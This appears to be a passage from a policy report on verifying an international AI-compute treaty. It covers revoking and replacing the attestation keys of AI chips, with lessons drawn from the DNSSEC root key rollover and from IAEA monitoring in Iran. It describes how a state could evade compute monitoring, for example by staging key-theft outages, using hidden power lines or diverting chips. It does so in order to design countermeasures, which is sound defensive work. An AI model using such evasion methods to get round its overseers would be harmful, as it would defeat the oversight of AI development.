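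Each of the two sites for ICANN's DNSSEC key has seven people called cryptographic officers. According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, ICANN needs credentials from three of the seven to use the key, and shares from five of another seven people to recover certain backup material. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) lists the first holders. Two of the East Coast officers came from the United States, and the other five came from Benin, Sweden, Brazil, Nepal and the Netherlands. The West Coast group included a Russian, and the recovery group included an American and a Chinese holder. Under a three-of-seven rule, the two Americans on the East Coast could not have activated the key by themselves.

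ICANN chose these people, and they don't represent their governments. They mainly help activate the equipment and confirm that the staff followed the rules. Some served for a very long time, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that one of the original American officers stayed until 2025. Rival states would probably want to appoint and replace their own holders, partly because somebody who holds a key for 15 years is an easy target for pressure.

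The location of the equipment is a bigger problem, because both sites are in the United States. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* explains that each officer has the key to a deposit box, and that the smart cards are at the sites. The American government could therefore stop the officers from using the root key by closing both sites, and might be able to seize the cards by breaking open the boxes. Shared control protects against a dishonest employee much better than against the government of the country where the equipment is kept, so treaty key holders should keep their signing devices in their own countries.

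ICANN replaced the DNS root key on 11 October 2026. It published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before the change, so that computers around the world could be updated to trust it. According to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), this takes so long because no higher key can sign the root key, so the old one has to sign the new one. Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, called the preparations smooth and predictable, although they work for Verisign and ICANN, the two organisations in charge.

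The change seems to have gone well. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement of 15 October that it had completed the switch as planned. ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. According to slides published by DNS-OARC, an organisation for DNS operators and researchers, ICANN will mark the key as revoked and later remove it.

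This was a planned replacement, and nobody claimed the old key had been stolen. After a theft, the old key could not safely be used to introduce the new one, because the thief could also use it to introduce a false key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) has separate procedures for a stolen key and a lost one. A treaty would also need separate procedures for these cases, and a second way to deliver a new key, such as handing it over at a meeting.

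ICANN also had a rule for undoing a bad change. *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (ICANN, 2018) reports that the problems after the first key replacement were far below the level at which ICANN would have gone back to the old key. The internet community had set that level beforehand. Treaty parties could similarly agree how many uncompromised chips a revocation may cut off before they reverse it. This would be much easier to negotiate before they knew whose chips were affected.

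The DNS root key is a politically easy case because hardly anyone gains when the DNS stops working. The nuclear monitoring systems described earlier are a closer match for a treaty between rivals. One of them shared control by having several people request each station's certificate. The test ban network can use other stations' signals if one key is in dispute. AI inspectors would have no such backup, so they would lose more from a wrong revocation.

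### How much proof should revocation require?

The parties could make revocation less contentious by treating it as a finding about the key and not about its owner. Once somebody has stolen a copy of a key, the key is useless as evidence, whether the thief was the inspected state, its rival or a criminal. The parties could therefore revoke it before they investigate whether anybody cheated.

The accuser can best prove that a key was stolen by using it. The neutral party picks a random number, and the accuser returns it signed with the key while the chip that should hold the key is switched off in a sealed crate, which shows that a copy exists. If the accuser's own spies stole the key, it might not want to do this, because it would have to explain how it got the copy. The accuser could still reject the chip's reports without explaining why.

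Most evidence will be weaker, and the standard should depend on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that someone has stolen the key, L the harm from leaving a stolen key valid, and C the harm from revoking a sound one. Revocation does less harm on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

If the chip can get a new key within a day, C is small. When L is nine times C, a 10 per cent chance of theft is enough to justify revocation. If the owner has to replace the chip because it can't get a new key, C might be as large as L, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 per chip in an example, and at that price replacing 10,000 chips would cost $300 million.

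Rivals would not agree on L and C during a dispute, since each would choose numbers that suited it. They could agree in advance on a standard for each type of chip and each kind of evidence. A flaw demonstrated on a randomly chosen chip might justify revoking the keys of every chip with the same firmware, while an unexplained report might justify action against only one chip.

### Time limits

An accused state can't prove that nobody ever copied a key, because copying may leave no trace. If a suspension lasted until the state proved its innocence, it might never end. The state should instead be able to end it by generating a new key while inspectors watch. The parties could then permanently revoke the old key without deciding whether it had been copied.

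Suspension and permanent revocation could need different majorities. With the five keys in the table, three signatures might suspend a key for 30 days, and four might revoke it permanently. One rival and the neutral party could then act quickly on a plausible warning, but could not permanently remove the other rival's chips. The accuser should not be allowed to suspend the same key again on the same evidence, or it could keep renewing the 30-day suspension for a year.

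While the keys are suspended, their chips should keep running and inspectors should check them in other ways. If the chips had to stop, even an honest mistake affecting 10,000 of them would lose 300,000 chip-days of computing over a 30-day suspension. If the accuser had no reasonable evidence, it could pay for the extra inspections.

The owner also needs a deadline for presenting the chip, perhaps ten days. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that inspectors may presume the refusal hides something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. If the owner misses the deadline, the suspension could become permanent without a fourth signature. This would stop a state from protecting a forged record by voting no and hiding the chip.

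### When the parties still disagree

The state may present the chip, let inspectors watch it generate a new key, and still deny that the old one had leaked. The new key can sign future reports, but the parties would still disagree about the old ones. They could mark those reports as disputed, and the inspectors could then ask the state to repeat parts of the work.

The harder case is a chip that can't get a new key. If revocation needs four signatures and the owner votes against it, the suspension expires and the key becomes valid again for everyone except the accuser, who can keep refusing it. Neutral states would have to decide for themselves whether to trust the key, so both sides should publish their reasons as far as secrecy allows.

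A treaty could avoid this outcome by letting the neutral party break the tie, but then a powerful state might have to scrap thousands of chips because of one vote it couldn't control. It would probably rather leave the treaty. For chips like these, the parties would do better to decide before the treaty starts who pays for replacements and how many spares each side keeps.

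## How would verification continue while keys are being replaced?

Revoking thousands of keys at once would leave inspectors without reliable attestation reports until the chips had new keys, which could take months. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI computing as using thousands of chips for multiple months, so a gap of that length would be long enough for a serious violation. During the gap, inspectors would have to rely on power meters, cameras and people, and the treaty would have to limit what the state could do with chips that inspectors couldn't check.

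### A hypothetical recovery

A hypothetical state has 100,000 AI chips in declared data centres, eight to a server. Researchers report a firmware flaw that lets the operator copy every key stored in a chip. The example assumes that the maker needs 30 days to fix the flaw, that patched chips can generate new random keys unrelated to the old ones, and that inspectors can reach every site.

On the first day, inspectors stop relying on new reports and mark the old ones that somebody could have forged. Over the next few days, the state stops moving chips, and the inspectors read the electricity meters, check the cameras and seal the servers. Baker and colleagues warn of hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, so inspectors look for those too. Generating new keys at this stage would be pointless, because the operator could copy them as easily as the old ones.

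Re-keying starts when the patch arrives on day 30. The flaw may also have exposed the endorsement keys, so a chip can't prove its identity with a signature, and people have to confirm it instead. One witness from each side watches a technician shut down a server, disconnect it from the network so that no other machine can answer for it, and check the chips' serial numbers against the inventory. The technician writes the patched firmware directly to the flash memory, because altered firmware could falsely report installing the update. Each chip then generates a new key, and both witnesses sign a record of its serial number and public key. They seal the server again, and whoever has authority under the treaty certifies the new keys from the signed records.

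At 1,000 chips a day, this takes 100 days. If each server takes 20 minutes, a day's 125 servers need about 42 hours of work, which six pairs of witnesses could do in eight-hour shifts.

The 30-day wait for the patch leaves 3 million chip-days without reliable reports. Re-keying adds about 5 million, because the average chip waits another 50 days for its new key. A prohibited training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days would need only 900,000 of these 8 million chip-days.

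Doubling the number of witnesses would cut the re-keying to 50 days and save about 2.5 million chip-days. But if a patch took 19 weeks, as Intel's fix for SGAxe did after the first results became public, the wait would add about 10 million chip-days. The parties would therefore gain more from a firm commitment by the maker to fix such flaws quickly than from a large reserve of witnesses. They also shouldn't count on reaching 1,000 chips a day immediately, since Estonia's update system had technical problems on its first day of general use.

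If the witnesses finish one site before going to the next, the last site could go unchecked for up to 130 days. They should start with the largest clusters and put the best sensors at the sites they will reach last.

### Taking a new inventory

The witnesses see every chip during re-keying, but the process takes more than three months. Before it ends, the state could remove some of the chips they saw first, or swap them for broken ones. Inspectors can check for this with a random sample.

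If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are missing or swapped, a randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being in order. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all in order is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing or swapped chip.

Aarne and Petrie do a similar calculation for newly manufactured devices. They find that testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of catching an attacker who has slipped in 1,000 compromised devices. (They describe this as the chance that the sample contains no compromised devices, but their formula gives the chance that it contains at least one.) In the example, the same rate would mean checking 100 chips, also with about a 63 per cent chance of success, so it is worth checking 300.

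The 95 per cent figure assumes that the state hands over its inventory before it learns which chips the inspectors will choose, that it can't bring in a chip from another site before the inspectors arrive, and that they always recognise a substitute. If the state had swapped all 1,000 chips and the inspectors recognised only half of the substitutes they checked, their chance of finding one would fall to 78 per cent, and they would need to check about 600 chips to get back to 95 per cent. Smaller diversions are harder to find. With 100 chips missing, a sample of 300 has only a 26 per cent chance of including one, and the inspectors would need to check about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent.

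A missing chip doesn't prove that the state cheated. An operator with 100,000 chips will send some away for repair and lose track of others. If it had mislaid 100, inspectors would have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, so they should take a larger sample before they accuse the state.

### Which remedy fits which break?

Witnessed re-keying suits a flaw that a patch can fix. The table compares it with the remedies for other breaks.

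| What went wrong | Remedy | Main cost | What the parties need beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firmware flaw exposed the keys | Patch, new version and new keys | Months without reliable reports | Chips that can make new keys that old firmware can't compute |
| Somebody stole keys from a few chips | Revocation of those chips | Loss of the chips until they get new keys or the owner replaces them | A separate key and certificate for each chip, and an inventory |
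| The main key failed but a second key is safe | Switch to the reserve key | Extra security hardware in every chip | A second key with its own generator, storage and certificate |
| The root seed leaked, or the hardware has a flaw that no patch can fix | Retirement of the whole generation | $3 billion for 100,000 chips at $30,000 each | Spare chips and an agreement on who pays |

A reserve key would have saved the most time in the example. Each patched chip could have used it to sign its new public key and sent the result over the network, so the parties would have needed witnesses only for spot checks. But this would have worked only if the flaw hadn't exposed the reserve key too. Estonia's second algorithm and Infineon's endorsement keys were safe because neither used the faulty code. A second key in the same memory as the first would probably have leaked with it. A state that could take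 the chip apart in a laboratory might extract even a well-separated key.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a more ambitious kind of redundancy for states that can't agree on one design. Two rival blocs would each build a security processor to the same specification, and a device containing both would lock if their outputs didn't match. Aarne and Petrie think raising the cost of security from, say, 5 to 10 per cent would be acceptable. The two processors would be less likely to share a flaw than two copies of one design, so one could keep signing while the other got a new key. But the treaty would need a rule for running on one processor, because the device would otherwise lock.

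Retiring chips is so expensive that the parties would look for alternatives. Baker and colleagues note that engineers could fit some external monitoring devices to insecure chips, which would probably be cheaper than replacing them.

### Evidence from outside the chips

Power meters would be the most useful substitute for attestation while the chips' keys are being replaced, because they don't depend on those keys. Inspectors can use them to see how many hours the chips were active and compare this with the work the state declares.

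For example, the state might declare a training run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. Chips rarely work at peak speed during training. If they average 40 per cent of that speed, the run should take about 29 days. If the meters show 40 days of activity, the inspectors can ask what the chips did for the other 11 days.

The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. Inspectors who assumed 50 per cent efficiency would expect the run to take 23 days and would wrongly suspect an honest state of hiding six days of work. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the efficiency inspectors assume.

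Meters can't show whether the state really did the work it declared. To check that, inspectors would repeat parts of the work on chips that both sides guard. These could be the same model as the state's chips, since a leaked key doesn't make a chip calculate incorrectly. But a hidden backdoor in that model could falsify the test results. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for this by having the state convert its code to run on the inspectors' own hardware. Simulating the state's chips in software would also work in principle, but one expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

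Network taps record data passing between servers and could sign their records with their own keys, but the taps would have the same weakness as the chips if they used the same security component or generated their keys with the same faulty code. Inspectors can read encrypted traffic only if the state shares the decryption keys or switches off the encryption. A tap on a 100-gigabyte-per-second connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only samples. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared work. Taps might help if the parties had installed them before the flaw appeared, but engineers could hardly design, vet and fit them in 130 days.

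Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation and don't depend on the chips. Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. During an outage, inspectors would also want to talk to the technicians who service the servers. Baker and colleagues suggest regularly sending relevant employees to the inspectors' office, each for the same length of time, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. A state could still limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and automation may reduce the number it needs.

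Intelligence agencies can keep working even if the state stops cooperating, and a leaked attestation key doesn't weaken their other sources. But neutral states can't easily check what an agency claims to have found, so intelligence would be better for choosing which site to inspect than for settling a dispute.

### What inspectors could not reconstruct in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with much longer interruptions in verification. It uses declarations, inspections and cameras to track nuclear material and equipment, and calls an unbroken record of that material and equipment "continuity of knowledge".

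In February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, including many of the monitoring measures. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* quotes the IAEA's warning that the remaining cameras could not go more than three months without servicing, a limit they reached on 24 August. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) describes a last-minute agreement in September that let inspectors service the equipment and keep it recording.

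That only postponed the loss, because in June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment the agency had installed to monitor the deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency will never be able to restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

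A second interruption began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States later joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency still estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, based on Iran's declarations, the agency's own checks up to the day before and the plants' past output. That included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

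In February 2026, the IAEA could give no information on the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Satellite images showed vehicles near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched material, and activity at two enrichment sites. Without access to those two sites, the agency could not confirm what the activity was for. Iran had let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged facilities at least once, but by mid-November it still had not let them return to the bombed ones, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the attacks.

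The IAEA still hopes to account for Iran's uranium but has given up on restoring the centrifuge records. This is probably because inspectors can measure the uranium again and compare it with their last figures, but have no earlier count of the centrifuges Iran made after the cameras were gone. Inspectors can similarly recount declared AI chips after an outage and check their serial numbers. However, as with the unrecorded centrifuge production, they may never be able to reconstruct the work those chips did during the outage unless meters or other recorders were running at the time.

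Those recorders would have to outlast the outage. Equipment that needed servicing every three months, like the IAEA's in 2021, might fail before the end of a 130-day recovery if the state kept inspectors out. But inspection should be easier after a key leak than after a bombing, because the data centres would be undamaged and the state might be willing to let inspectors in.

### Staging or prolonging an outage

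A state that wanted 90 days for a prohibited training run could get them by claiming that someone had stolen its chips' keys. It could also prolong a real outage by objecting to the patch or cancelling the witnesses' visits on security grounds. In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that threats and acts of aggression had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Inspectors had been in real danger in June 2025, which shows how hard it can be to tell a good reason for delay from an excuse.

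An AI treaty should say that the failure of one layer of verification never suspends the others. Inspectors would keep visiting sites, reading meters and interviewing staff, whatever had happened to the keys. The IAEA similarly says that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances", as quoted in Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*. A state could still refuse to let inspectors in, as Iran has shown. Kayhan Life's *Checking Iran’s Enriched Uranium Stock Is Long Overdue, IAEA Report Says* describes the agency asking for access five months after the attacks so that it could rule out the diversion of nuclear material. The treaty therefore also needs to ensure that a state gains nothing from an outage.

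A cap on computing would do this most directly. In the example, the chips spend about 8 million chip-days without reliable keys. A cap that let the state use 20 per cent of that time would still allow 1.6 million chip-days, more than enough for the prohibited run. A 10 per cent cap would allow about 800,000, slightly less than the run needs. Inspectors could enforce the cap with power meters, but they shouldn't rely on locks inside the chips, because the same flaw might let the operator bypass them. The cap would stop applying to each chip when it got its new key, which would give the state a reason to replace the keys quickly.

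A 10 per cent cap would cost an honest state about $350 million in lost computing, at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations. The treaty could reduce this loss by exempting work that inspectors can check in other ways, such as repeating parts of it on guarded chips. It could also let more chips run if the state split them into small, disconnected groups. However, Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small clusters, so the groups might not stay harmless for long.

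A cap would also give the inspecting state a reason to prolong the outage, since every day of delay would hold back its rival. It could withhold its witnesses or dispute their records. The rules should therefore apply to both sides. If the inspected state cancels a week of visits, its cap could fall from 10 to 5 per cent. If the inspecting state's witnesses don't arrive, neutral ones could replace them so that re-keying continues. If a state causes the outage through an attack or sabotage, the treaty should not let it benefit from the cap.

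After the outage, the inspected state would have to account for the computing it did under the cap. It would need to keep everything required to repeat each large job, and inspectors could repeat a larger share of this work than usual.

The parties could rehearse the whole procedure before they needed it. A rehearsal at a site with 5,000 chips would take five days at the rate in the example. It would show whether 20 minutes per server was realistic, whether the two sides' records matched, and how many chips failed to restart.
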